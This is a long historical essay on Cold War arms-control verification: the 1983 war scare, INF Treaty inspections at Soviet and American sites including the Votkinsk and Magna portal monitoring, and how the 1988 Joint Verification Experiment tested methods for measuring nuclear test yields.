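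Miles makes a strong case that the Politburo did not expect an attack, but he wrote before the State Department published Perroots's memorandum in February 2021. Given the order to the 4th Air Army, an accident or an American counter-alert might still have led to fighting that neither government wanted. The Archive argues that the scare was real but finds no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent. The remaining dispute is mainly about how frightened the leaders were and how much could have gone wrong below them.

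Even on the more alarming account, Able Archer did not make Moscow more willing to accept inspectors. Soviet negotiators walked out of the INF talks later that month. Gorbachev, then in the Politburo, said afterwards that the exercise had never come to his attention, so it can't have been one of his reasons for accepting inspection.

It may have affected Reagan more. For over a year, the CIA's top officials dismissed the reports of Soviet fear as propaganda, but Reagan took the reports seriously, according to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021). Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, remembered him as more doubtful. Reagan's diary deserves more weight because he wrote it at the time. On 18 November 1983, he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to reassure them, though he didn't mention the exercise. He wanted better channels to Moscow,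 but the entry doesn't mention verification.

Fear of a disguised attack is more closely connected to the Stockholm agreement of 1986. In November 1983 the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, complained that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to tell from preparations for aggression. Under the Stockholm rules, a worried government could send inspectors to look. Inspection therefore addressed the danger directly, rather than checking a promise to give up weapons. Yet the Soviet military and the KGB were still resisting it in 1986. The rules also applied according to the number of troops and tanks in the field, so they would have covered the large manoeuvres of autumn 1983 but not a headquarters exercise like Able Archer.

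### What the leaders believed, and when

Reagan and Gorbachev jointly declared at Geneva in November 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and that neither side would seek military superiority. Reagan had used almost the same words about nuclear war in a speech to the Japanese parliament on 11 November 1983, the last day of Able Archer. The historian Beth Fischer once argued that he changed course in 1983 and 1984. In a chapter for Gassert and colleagues, she now presents him as a consistent opponent of nuclear weapons, who thought them immoral and feared a catastrophic accident. Most of his advisers disagreed with him.

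Soviet military planners had reached a similar conclusion much earlier. Their doctrine called for advances of 150 kilometres a day in a European war. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that an army could not advance even 50 kilometres a day on a nuclear battlefield, and that most of its soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. The planners could not say so publicly, because Communist Party doctrine required victory. In June 1983, Andropov told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that war through miscalculation was a common foe. Soviet officials therefore understood the danger years before Moscow let inspectors near its missiles.

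Geneva did change what each leader knew about the other. By the summer of 1985, the General Staff had almost finished a plan for abolishing nuclear weapons but was waiting for a good moment to present it. After Gorbachev learned at Geneva that Reagan also wanted abolition, he took up the plan enthusiastically and published it in January 1986 with his offer of on-site inspection. This is the best evidence for the shared-danger claim, since the offer came within two months of a joint statement about the danger. But in that statement the two sides had promised only to agree on effective verification, without settling what that meant. The officers who drafted the plan thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse it, and Soviet negotiators took months to act on the offer.

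Gorbachev was also becoming less afraid of the United States. Anatoly Chernyaev, soon to be his foreign policy adviser, wrote in his diary that Gorbachev knew the risk he was taking was not real, "because no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". Savranskaya and Blanton find that by early 1987 Soviet leaders had largely stopped fearing Reagan's missile defence program as a first-strike weapon, partly because Soviet scientists doubted it would work. The two summits had also built some trust. Moscow made its boldest proposals on inspection in March 1987.

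Soviet willingness to admit inspectors therefore grew while fear of an American attack was shrinking. This may be because a government that expects an attack will see an inspector as someone who could be choosing targets. Andropov had told the KGB in 1981 that whichever side knew more about the other's preparations would gain the advantage long before the missiles hit. Being seen is less of a risk for a government that mainly fears an accident or a misunderstanding. The historian Bernd Greiner, also writing in Gassert and colleagues' volume, treats fear and distrust as closely linked throughout the Cold War, with the arms race feeding both. On that view, the fear of 1983 was more likely to lead the Soviet Union to refuse inspectors than to accept them.

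### Protesters and a reactor

Ordinary people were frightened too. KGB officers in Ukraine recorded citizens asking whether a third world war was possible. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* describes massive antinuclear demonstrations in response to the planned deployment of Pershing II and cruise missiles. Reagan wrote that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about the destruction of a Kansas town, left him "greatly depressed", but he had already been calling for nuclear reductions for years.

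The peace movements failed to stop the deployment of American missiles. They may have encouraged Moscow to wait, since Soviet officials had assured their allies that it would not go ahead. In the longer run, public pressure gave Western governments a reason to want a treaty, and it gave Gorbachev an audience in Europe that he did not want to lose. But most protesters wanted fewer missiles, and inspection was at most a means to that end. The American demand for strict inspection came more from public suspicion that the Soviets cheated than from the protests.

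In an article reproduced by the Gorbachev Foundation (2006), Gorbachev wrote that the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station on 26 April 1986 "opened my eyes like nothing else" to what a nuclear bomb might do. Experts had told him that a single SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, could contain 100 Chernobyls. He was writing 20 years later, but notes from the time also show how badly the accident shook him. According to *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl*, he told the Politburo in July that civil defence and the medical services had been unprepared and that there had not even been enough dosimeters. With so little preparation, the state had little hope of coping with a nuclear war.

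Chernobyl also showed the harm secrecy could do. *Political Fallout* (2017), an article in *Slavic Review*, reports that the Soviet civil defence organisation wanted to inform the public promptly and move people to safety, while the Communist Party and the KGB worried about the consequences. On 5 June Gorbachev told the Politburo that it was "responsible to the entire world" and complained that ministries cared only about their own tasks, according to Chernyaev's record, *CC CPSU Politburo Session, June 5, 1986*. However, he was talking about the clean-up, and the surviving extract does not mention foreign inspectors.

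Chernobyl cannot have been decisive in opening missile bases, because Gorbachev had offered on-site inspection three months before the accident. Hotta found that it did not determine the Stockholm decision either. The accident probably made it harder for the KGB and the military to defend secrecy in general, which would have helped Gorbachev in arguments he was already having.

### Frightened governments that refused

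Fear of nuclear war was not enough to open military sites to inspectors after the Cuban missile crisis. Anatoly Dobrynin, Soviet ambassador in Washington from 1962 to 1986, considered the crisis the only Cold War episode with a real potential for a military clash between the superpowers. Nine months after the crisis, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The crisis may well have made both governments keener to agree on something, but the test ban they signed needed no inspectors.

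Fear of nuclear war did not determine how much access Moscow would accept, because Moscow gave different answers in 1963 and 1987 despite the same fear. A defender of the shared-danger claim could fairly reply that Khrushchev had a smaller arsenal to hide, whereas Gorbachev had parity, but that would mean the answer changed with the military balance.

The American retreat to narrower inspections in August 1987 also fits the claim poorly. Nuclear war would have been as terrible then as in March, yet American agencies fought to keep Soviet inspectors out. Their job was to guard secrets, so their resistance may not show what Reagan feared. But Reagan approved the narrower inspections himself, and few people in his government hated nuclear weapons more. By then Gorbachev had agreed to eliminate all the missiles, so Reagan could get the disarmament he wanted with fewer inspectors.

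Reagan was sometimes willing to share far more than his officials were. He repeatedly offered to give the Soviet Union American missile defence technology, because he thought nuclear weapons would become useless if both sides had defences. In February 1987 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, told him that the idea "scared the pants off" some officials, Weinberger included. They shared the president's wish to avoid nuclear war but did not think it justified handing over military technology.

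Governments have also accepted inspectors when they were not especially afraid of nuclear war. Moscow did so in the Antarctic Treaty and the 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, though neither gave foreign inspectors access to much of military value.

Fear of nuclear war helped bring Reagan and Gorbachev to negotiate, and the Pershing II gave Moscow a particular reason to finish the INF Treaty. Fear had much less effect on how much access inspectors got. That depended on what Washington required for a treaty, whether both sides would accept the same access, and what else the inspectors might see. For example, American inspectors were stationed at the gates of the Votkinsk missile plant because a banned missile and a permitted one had similar-looking stages, which would have been a problem regardless of how much the two leaders feared war.

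## What did INF inspectors see, at missile bases and at the gates of Votkinsk and Magna?

The INF Treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, and a month later American and Soviet inspectors arrived in each other's countries. Reagan had created the On-Site Inspection Agency that January, within the Defense Department, to send American teams abroad and to escort Soviet teams at American sites. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the agency's official history, records early plans for up to 400 staff and a budget of more than $120 million a year. The FBI chose the deputy director who handled counterintelligence. Soviet inspectors worked for the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in Moscow under General Vladimir Medvedev, who had helped prepare the treaty's final documents.

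### Five kinds of inspection

For all five kinds of INF inspection, each country sent only its own citizens and could reject individuals on the other's list of inspectors.

| Kind | What inspectors checked | When | Largest team | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Declared numbers of missiles, launchers and equipment | July and August 1988 | 10 | 24 hours |
| Elimination | Destruction of missiles, launchers and equipment | Until mid-1991 | 20 | None fixed |
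| Close-out | Bases and support sites that had given up their INF role | Within 60 days of the scheduled closure | 10 | 24 hours |
| Short-notice | Current and former INF sites | For 13 years: 20 visits a year for three years, 15 for the next five, 10 for the last five | 10 | 24 hours |
| Portal monitoring | Traffic leaving one missile plant in each country | For up to 13 years | 30 | Continuous |

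The short-notice quotas allowed each side 185 visits over the life of the inspections. Inspectors could go only to sites listed in a memorandum attached to the treaty. None of the five kinds of inspection was a challenge inspection, because Washington had retreated from that demand in 1987. Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, the agency's first director, said in a 1989 talk, *The INF Treaty*, that this was not an "anyplace, anytime" system.

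Both countries had the same inspection rights, but the Soviet Union had far more sites to open. Lajoie counted 133 Soviet facilities at 117 locations in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, against 32 American sites in the United States and Western Europe, though other counts of the American sites range from 31 to 34. In the first 60 days, American teams carried out 114 inspections and Soviet teams 31, according to a chapter of Harahan's history reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet Union also had to destroy 1,846 missiles, and the United States 846. Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, calls this reciprocity of results, because both sides would end up with none of these missiles, however many they started with.

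### From the airport to the missile

The inspecting side announced a team at least 16 hours before it landed but did not say which site it would visit. For a short-notice visit, the team leader named the site between four and 24 hours after landing. The host then had nine hours to get the inspectors there and one hour to stop missiles, launchers and support equipment from leaving. When the team arrived, escorts gave it a diagram showing where each missile and launcher stood, and the inspectors could guard the exits while they searched.

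The treaty's inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, let inspectors look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold one of the other side's banned missiles, stages or launchers, or certain support equipment. They could only measure smaller things from the outside. If the host showed that even the smallest banned item could not get into a space, the search of that space ended. Inspectors brought cameras, but the escorts took the photographs at their request, on instant film that produced a print for each side. Before a visit, the host checked that the team's equipment could not do anything unconnected with the inspection.

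The Soviet Union was allowed to convert SS-20 bases for the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty did not cover. Inspectors who returned to a converted base could not open an SS-25's canister, and an SS-20 might fit inside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains how they told the two missiles apart. An SS-25 carried one nuclear warhead and an SS-20 carried three, so they gave off different patterns of fast neutrons. Inspectors held a neutron detector to the canister and compared the reading with benchmark measurements that an American team had taken in the summer of 1989. This was a form of managed access, since the canister stayed closed.

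Inspectors got much closer to the banned missiles. Soviet officers first told the Americans that nobody ever took an SS-20 out of its climate-controlled canister because it became too unstable. Eventually they took one out, separated its two stages and let the Americans weigh and measure both with American instruments. A team under Commander John Williams visited six Soviet elimination sites and measured one randomly chosen missile of each type, and later teams used those figures as their standard. At Kapustin Yar, a missile test site, Lajoie watched several of his inspectors step inside an SS-20's canister to get out of the rain. He had been a military attaché in Moscow four years earlier, and he reflected that coming within 100 miles of the site then would have got him into serious trouble.

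Tamara McKenna, a Coast Guard lieutenant who interpreted on 34 inspections, expected formality and was surprised by how hard her Soviet hosts worked to show her team everything. The hosts had known for months which sites would be open to inspection, so their helpfulness is better evidence that Moscow wanted the treaty to work than that it had nothing hidden elsewhere.

### Watching the missiles go

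At elimination sites, inspectors checked that each missile was of the right type, withdrew to a safe distance while the host destroyed it, and went back to look at what was left. The Soviets blew up most of their SS-20s. They destroyed another 72 by launching them, which the treaty allowed for the first six months. The Americans burned the fuel out of Pershing motors, crushed the casings, and sawed their cruise missiles in half. Counting launchers, canisters and other equipment, the Soviet Union had to destroy about 6,000 items in front of American inspectors. It destroyed the last declared SS-20 on 11 May 1991.

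Richter points out that the treaty had no rules for counting, checking or dismantling warheads. Each country removed the nuclear device and the guidance system before a missile reached the elimination site, and kept both. The inspectors therefore saw delivery vehicles destroyed, but not warheads, and neither government had to show the other how it built its warheads.

Missile factories were also closed to baseline and short-notice inspectors, and nobody could search a site that was missing from the list. For everything outside the listed sites, each side still depended on national technical means, which Lajoie considered far more important than his own inspectors. To help satellites, the treaty let each government ask the other, six times a year for up to three years, to open the shelter roofs at a named base for long-range mobile missiles. The host had to comply within six hours and keep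 the missiles on display until 12 hours after the request. The *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (U.S. Department of State, 1987) applied this to both countries, but its main use was to check that SS-25 bases held no SS-20s.

### Why Votkinsk needed resident inspectors

Under the treaty, each side could monitor the gates of a plant where the other assembled a permitted missile if one of its stages looked like a stage of a banned missile. The Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow, had produced the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25 from parts made in other factories.

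The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, but both left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, another chapter of Harahan's history, gives the length of the second stage as 2.87 metres for the SS-20 and 3.07 metres for the SS-25, a difference of 20 centimetres. Lajoie put the difference at less than six inches (about 15 centimetres). American negotiators worried that the Soviets might ship a banned SS-20 inside a canister made for the legal SS-25.

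Lajoie admitted that a government planning to cheat would probably not do so at the one plant in the country with 30 Americans living outside it. But the monitoring still made cheating harder. To keep making SS-20s, the Soviet Union would have had to set up a second assembly line somewhere else and hide it from satellites, rather than use the workers and tools it already had at Votkinsk.

### One missile leaves the plant

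The Americans installed their equipment in stages, and the last of it began working in March 1990. From then on, a missile leaving Votkinsk by rail went through these steps.

1. The plant told the inspectors that a shipment was coming, if it was big and heavy enough to be an SS-20 or its longest stage, and declared whether it contained a missile.
2. As the railcar approached, sensors in the ground set off an alarm in the Americans' data centre. Signals and gates stopped the car, and an infrared device traced its outline and compared it with the dimensions of an SS-20.
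3. Inspectors measured the railcar. If it had been too small or too light for a banned missile, they would have let it go.
4. They climbed inside and measured the length and diameter of the canister, with Soviet escorts watching and certifying the figures.
5. Up to eight times a year, they could have the canister opened in a heated building and look at the missile, which had to stay inside.
6. A cable pulled the railcar through an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage.

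At the end of each month, the team leader wrote a report listing the missiles that had left and the measurements taken. Both sides signed it, and each kept an original. If a vehicle was large enough to hold an SS-20 but had been declared not to contain a missile, it followed a different route, and the Soviets had to show that nothing inside was banned.

The eight openings could deter cheating but could not rule it out. Suppose the plant shipped 40 missiles a year (an invented figure) and one was a disguised SS-20. Inspectors opening eight canisters at random would have a 20 percent chance of finding it. If five were disguised, the chance of finding at least one would be about 69 percent. Even with a canister open, it was hard to see past the third stage to the second, the one that mattered. X-raying every missile would depend much less on luck, and Washington did not regard its monitoring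 as fully operational until CargoScan was running.

### Thirty Americans outside the gate

The first team reached Votkinsk on 2 July 1988 and began patrolling the plant's 4.7-kilometre perimeter on its first day. The inspectors worked from a compound of about two and a half acres, 50 yards from the main exit. They could watch everything that came out but could not enter the plant. Most of the compound's residents were civilians from Hughes Technical Services, a contractor that supplied technicians, linguists, medical staff and cooks. A handful of officers from the On-Site Inspection Agency led them.

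Phyllis Sanders, a trauma nurse from California who joined in 1991, described the work in a letter that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. Everyone took turns working 12-hour shifts in a small metal building, watching the traffic. Inspectors had to ask 24 hours ahead to leave the compound. The Soviets refused about half the time, and escorts went along on every trip. Sanders still called the experience "the adventure of all adventures", and recalled dinners with Soviet officials at a country house in the forest.

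Relations between the two sides became friendly. The Moscow Times (2012) reported that the Soviet Defence Ministry had hired young women with language degrees to work at the monitoring sites, and that some marriages followed. George Connell, a Marine colonel and one of the first American commanders at Votkinsk, spoke warmly of General Medvedev many years later. While serving there, however, Connell told a reporter that he was "paid to be skeptical" and that the Soviets had to prove everything to him.

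### What Moscow got at Magna

The United States did not assemble any permitted missile that looked like a Pershing II, so the main rule would have given the Soviet Union no American plant to monitor. The treaty let it monitor a former production plant instead, and the two governments agreed on Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, Utah. The plant had made Pershing II rocket motors from 1982 until June 1987, six months before Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty.

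The Magna plant was still making other rocket motors. The company put up a double fence, nine feet high and two miles long, around the 185 acres where it had made the banned ones, and between 400 and 500 vehicles a week used that area. A Soviet team of 22 under Colonel Anatoly Samarin arrived on 2 July 1988 and waited until the 5th to begin, out of respect for the American holiday. They watched every vehicle that left but, like the Americans at Votkinsk, could not enter the plant. When the plant declared a large cargo, they used a tape and a fixed rod to check whether it was longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02, the dimensions of the Pershing II's first stage.

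People in Utah invited the inspectors to speak at clubs and take part in sports events. The Soviet government paid American builders $1.6 million for the inspectors' apartments in the nearby town of West Jordan, which had a swimming pool and a tennis court. The Deseret News' *Work Done, 151 Russian Inspectors to Go Home* reports that the inspectors at first had to stay within 31 miles of their compound, but escorts later took them to national parks all over the state.

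Magna gave the Soviets much less military information than Votkinsk gave the Americans. At Magna, the Soviets could confirm that the plant had not gone back to making Pershing motors, and could see the size of some other motors. At Votkinsk, the Americans were measuring every new SS-25, a missile still entering service. The Soviet right to be in Utah even depended on that missile, because after the second year both countries would lose the right to monitor a plant if neither assembled a missile like the SS-25 for 12 months in a row.

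Gorbachev had insisted on strict reciprocity, and without a similar Soviet compound at Magna, he would have found it hard to defend the American one at Votkinsk to his own military. Having inspectors at both plants also gave each government a reason to treat the other's team well. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues in Utah, and the American commanders flew to Magna to see conditions for themselves, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the history. The two teams moved into permanent housing about two weeks apart.

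### The railcars that left without a scan

CargoScan caused the most serious quarrel. The Soviets had to approve its design and put up its buildings, and a detailed agreement on its use was not ready until December 1989. In Washington, treaty opponents such as Senator Jesse Helms cited the delay as evidence that nobody could verify such agreements. The Americans installed the X-ray source in January 1990 and declared the machine ready in February. The Soviets objected to the safety procedures, the rules for joint operation and the storage of images on magnetic tape.

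Justin Lifflander, an inspector at Votkinsk who later became business editor at The Moscow Times, recalls in that newspaper's *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that the Soviets worried powerful X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel and reveal details of its design. Both concerns were reasonable. The SS-25 was probably going to be aimed at the United States, and an image sharp enough to measure its second stage might also show how it was built. The objection to magnetic tape fits the second concern, because American analysts could study a stored image for years.

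On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The Americans measured it and asked for a scan, and the Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to keep the car in the inspection building while their governments talked, and they watched it together for eight days. Two Washington Post columnists reported that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on American technicians, but Lifflander denied it. He remembered the guards putting their rifles on the floor and throwing a foam football around with the inspectors. The Defence Ministry was fining the factory for late delivery, and its managers asked the Americans, half in jest, to help pay the fines, which had reached $27,000.

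On the evening of 9 March the Soviets announced that the car was leaving. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, declared that the Soviets were denying the United States its treaty rights and asked them to open the canister, which they did. The inspectors looked inside by flashlight and saw the three stages of what appeared to be an SS-25. The car then left without a scan. Two more missiles followed the same day, and the Americans had only their outside measurements for those.

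Secretary of State James Baker protested to Shevardnadze, and the two governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of talks, the experts agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the machine could measure. By the end of March the Americans were scanning missiles. The US government classed the episode as an "ambiguity" rather than a violation, which made it easier to settle.

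The older procedures limited the damage from the dispute. The treaty already allowed eight openings a year, so the inspectors could still look inside one missile while the two sides argued about the X-ray. Because they were stationed at the gate, they also knew how many missiles had left without a scan. Neither side tried to close the site or send the other's inspectors home, even though the dispute involved one of the Soviet Union's newest strategic weapons.

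### From banned missiles to permitted ones

START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, gave the inspectors at Votkinsk a second job. Besides looking for a missile that INF banned, they now counted missiles that Russia was allowed to build, because satellites could not reliably count mobile launchers. From January 1995 the Americans monitored the plant under both treaties, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a 2007 fact sheet from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which by then ran the site. They recorded a unique identifier on each SS-25, and later on each SS-27, its successor. START did not allow X-ray images, so inspectors measured and looked over each canister, which told them less about the missile but was enough for a count.

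Monitoring arrangements at the other START sites were short-lived. American inspectors spent only five months at Pavlograd in Ukraine, where the Soviet Union had assembled another long-range missile. Russia had the right to monitor a plant at Promontory, Utah, that had assembled the American Peacekeeper missile, but the right lapsed in April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that production had stopped. INF monitoring ended at both Votkinsk and Magna on 31 May 2001, when the 13-year period ended. The Americans stayed at Votkinsk under START, but Russia no longer had any resident inspectors in the United States.

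That arrangement lasted until START expired in December 2009. Brookings' *The End of START, the End Game of START's Follow-On*, written shortly before, listed the American presence at Votkinsk among the hardest verification issues because Russia wanted it to end. AFP's *US, Russia uphold 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact* (2009) cited reports that Washington had asked for an extension and Moscow had refused. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Obama administration officials had told Congress they had been "stuck" with a deal made under George W. Bush. Paula DeSutter, who had overseen verification under Bush, replied that there had been only a proposal, sent in November 2008. She said it left out Votkinsk because the Bush team did not plan to limit missiles and so did not need to count them.

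These accounts are compatible. Russia had little reason to keep hosting inspectors after its own had left Utah, and an American proposal that omitted the site made it harder for the next administration to insist on including it. The last 20 inspectors left on 4 December 2009, more than 21 years after the first team arrived. New START, the treaty that followed, had no portal monitoring. Instead, each side had to notify the other within 48 hours when a missile left the factory, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

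## Did trial inspections help rivals reach binding agreements?

At Votkinsk, the Americans and the Soviets quarrelled over an X-ray machine after their treaty was in force, but with nuclear tests they tried out the equipment before the treaties took effect. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. Two years later, the US Senate approved two treaties that had been waiting since the 1970s. The two governments had decided to fix the treaties before they planned the experiment, so the sequence alone does not show that the trial led to the approval.

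### A limit that nobody agreed how to measure

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It limited underground weapons tests to a yield, or explosive energy, of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the figure to 150 because the defense secretary insisted on it. Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of the three limits.

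Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, describes the talks in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. Both sides knew that even the country testing a bomb could not predict its yield exactly, so they agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations. They also promised to exchange the yields and locations of earlier tests and details of the surrounding rock, which would have helped each side estimate the other's yields more accurately. But the exchange would take place only on ratification, and some senators were unwilling to ratify because they doubted the estimates. The data that might have reassured them therefore stayed secret. Both governments observed the limit from 1976, but without the data they had agreed they needed to check it.

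A companion agreement, the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of May 1976, covered explosions for purposes such as digging canals. It allowed groups of explosions totalling up to 1,500 kilotons, as long as no single explosion exceeded 150. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol to the Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* reproduces the access rules. If a group's planned total exceeded 150 kilotons, observers from the other country could examine the rock, watch the explosives go into the ground and measure the shock wave with sensors in the same hole. Above 500 kilotons, they could also set up a local seismic network. They could not look inside the explosives' canisters or examine design papers or firing equipment.

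The negotiators also had to keep observers from using their measuring equipment to spy. Observers who brought their own equipment would deliver two identical sets in sealed containers. The host would choose which set they used and could keep the other until 30 days after the explosion. During the explosion, two recorders would run side by side, and a random draw would decide which one the observers took home. Anyone who hid an extra sensor would risk leaving it with the host. Neither country ever really used these rules, Ifft writes, because both lost interest in large peaceful explosions. Still, by 1976 Moscow had agreed on paper to let Americans measure a shock wave beside a Soviet nuclear device, though not at a weapons test site.

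### Estimating a yield from far away

An underground explosion sends waves through the earth that seismic stations can record thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists measure the size of the waves, correct for distance and average the results from many stations to get a magnitude $m$. They then convert the magnitude into a yield $q$, in kilotons, with a formula of this kind:

$$m = A + B\log q + \text{bias correction}$$

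The constants $A$ and $B$ come from past explosions of known yield. The American values came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, but the geology of the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan was different. The *Executive Summary* of a 1988 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment explains that hot rock under Nevada absorbs much of the energy, while cold, solid rock under Kazakhstan transmits it well. Without a correction, a Soviet bomb looks bigger than an identical American one. American scientists had known of the problem since the 1960s, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

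In 1977 the scientific panel advising the Air Force's monitoring centre accepted that Soviet readings needed a correction, but it recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. As a result, legal tests near the limit could look like violations, and from 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. British seismologists used a different method that gave lower yields, and Ifft says that experts eventually accepted their estimates as more accurate. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests might have had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. The same methods gave estimates above the limit for about as many American tests, and random error could explain all of these high estimates.

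American officials usually described the seismic estimates as accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95 out of 100 estimates of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that the Soviets could therefore test at 300 kilotons and appear to comply with the 150-kiloton limit. But a country that cheats can't control whether an estimate is too high or too low. If it exploded five 225-kiloton bombs, it would have about a two-in-three chance of producing at least one estimate above 300 kilotons. A single legal test at the limit would have only a one-in-40 chance of producing an estimate that high.

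Seismologists could also reduce the random error by combining estimates from different kinds of seismic wave. If $Z$ independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of $K$, the combined factor is $K^{1/\sqrt{Z}}$, so three methods that are each accurate to a factor of two give a result accurate to a factor of about 1.5. Most of the systematic error would disappear if the Soviets revealed the true yields of a few past tests.

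### A cable in the next hole

The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet nuclear tests at the test site, using a technique called CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments). Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one holding the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how quickly the cable shortens over a few thousandths of a second. This gives the speed of the shock wave. The physicist Lamb explains that a bigger explosion produces a faster shock wave.

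The administration said that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar types of rock. It also called the measurement direct, but van der Vink and Paine object that CORRTEX, like seismology, infers the yield from the movement of rock. An error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable could change the result by about 50 kilotons. The result also depended on which part of the recording analysts used. For an American test in granite with a known yield of 62 kilotons, a broad stretch of the recording gave estimates from 45 to 175 kilotons. A narrower stretch gave 45 to 75, but analysts needed experience of similar tests in similar rock to choose it. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismology.

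CORRTEX works only if the host announces a test and lets foreigners drill beside the bomb. It could therefore be used to check a limit on declared tests, but it could not detect a secret test under the complete ban that Gorbachev wanted.

### American seismologists in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing in August 1985 and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined, but Reagan declined. In May 1986, four months before the Stockholm agreement on inspecting troops, the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three temporary seismic stations around the Kazakhstan test site. The project included chemical explosions of known size to calibrate seismic measurements in the area, and one station clearly recorded a ten-ton blast 255 kilometres away.

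The project showed that the Soviet government would let Americans run instruments near one of its most secret sites, at least if they were scientists from outside government. The US government did little to build on this. In July 1987, members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union. Van der Vink and Paine report that the Soviets seemed ready to accept them. The White House rejected the proposal, while complaining that seismologists had no hard data on Soviet tests. In April 1988, a consortium of American universities, the Geological Survey and the Soviet Academy began a joint program that planned about 20 stations.

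### Two explosions in 1988

Reagan made Gorbachev a counter-offer in 1986. The United States would negotiate further limits on testing, step by step, if they first solved the verification problems in the two unratified treaties. Gorbachev agreed, and specialists from the nuclear weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva in 1987. That year Soviet officials said they would reconsider their opposition to on-site measurement if someone could show that it did not reveal how a bomb was built. At the Washington summit in December, the two governments agreed to test this by experiment.

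Soviet technicians were already in Nevada when Shultz and Shevardnadze signed the 105-page agreement in May 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reports that 45 Soviets were working there by August. They had to stay at Mercury, a government outpost, while the United States conducted six other tests. Americans could not enter the fenced Soviet trailer camp without an invitation, and signs near the cables connecting Soviet equipment to the bomb warned of deadly force. In Kazakhstan, the Soviets let American military transports land at the test site and invited the American team to drill the measuring hole with its own rig. In July, the Soviets found tools, wire, and soil and rock samples packed among three Americans' belongings. The State Department said the three would not return, and preparations continued.

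On 28 June each side gave the other data on five of its past tests, along with rock cores from its test areas. This resembled the exchange that the 1974 negotiators had tied to ratification. It did not require anyone to trust CORRTEX, and it may have improved the seismic estimates more than either explosion did.

The Nevada test took place on 17 August, and both teams were to try both methods. Van der Vink and Paine relate that CORRTEX gave 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have put the American test over the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that Soviet seismic instruments had recorded 140, exactly the planned yield. The State Department insisted that the test had complied. The readings are compatible, because an uncertainty factor of 1.3 around 140 kilotons gives a range of about 108 to 182. One explosion could not show which method was better, and TASS had an obvious interest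 in the answer.

On 14 September the teams switched roles, and the Americans measured a Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Ifft recalls that both sides were satisfied with the results of the two tests and became more confident that they could verify the treaty.

In a statement that day, before any detailed comparison, the White House said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective and nonintrusive and "should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use" (Reagan Library, 1988). A statement in the Reagan Library from the day of the Nevada test had described the purpose in similar terms. Washington saw the experiment mainly as a way to persuade the Soviets to accept CORRTEX.

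### A treaty that arrived as the tests were ending

The new protocols gave each side part of what it wanted. Under the Threshold Treaty, a country had to announce all its tests. The other country could use CORRTEX on tests above 50 kilotons and send inspectors to tests above 35 kilotons. It could also record specified tests at three seismic stations on the testing country's territory. The Senate unanimously consented to both treaties on 25 September 1990, and they took effect on 11 December.

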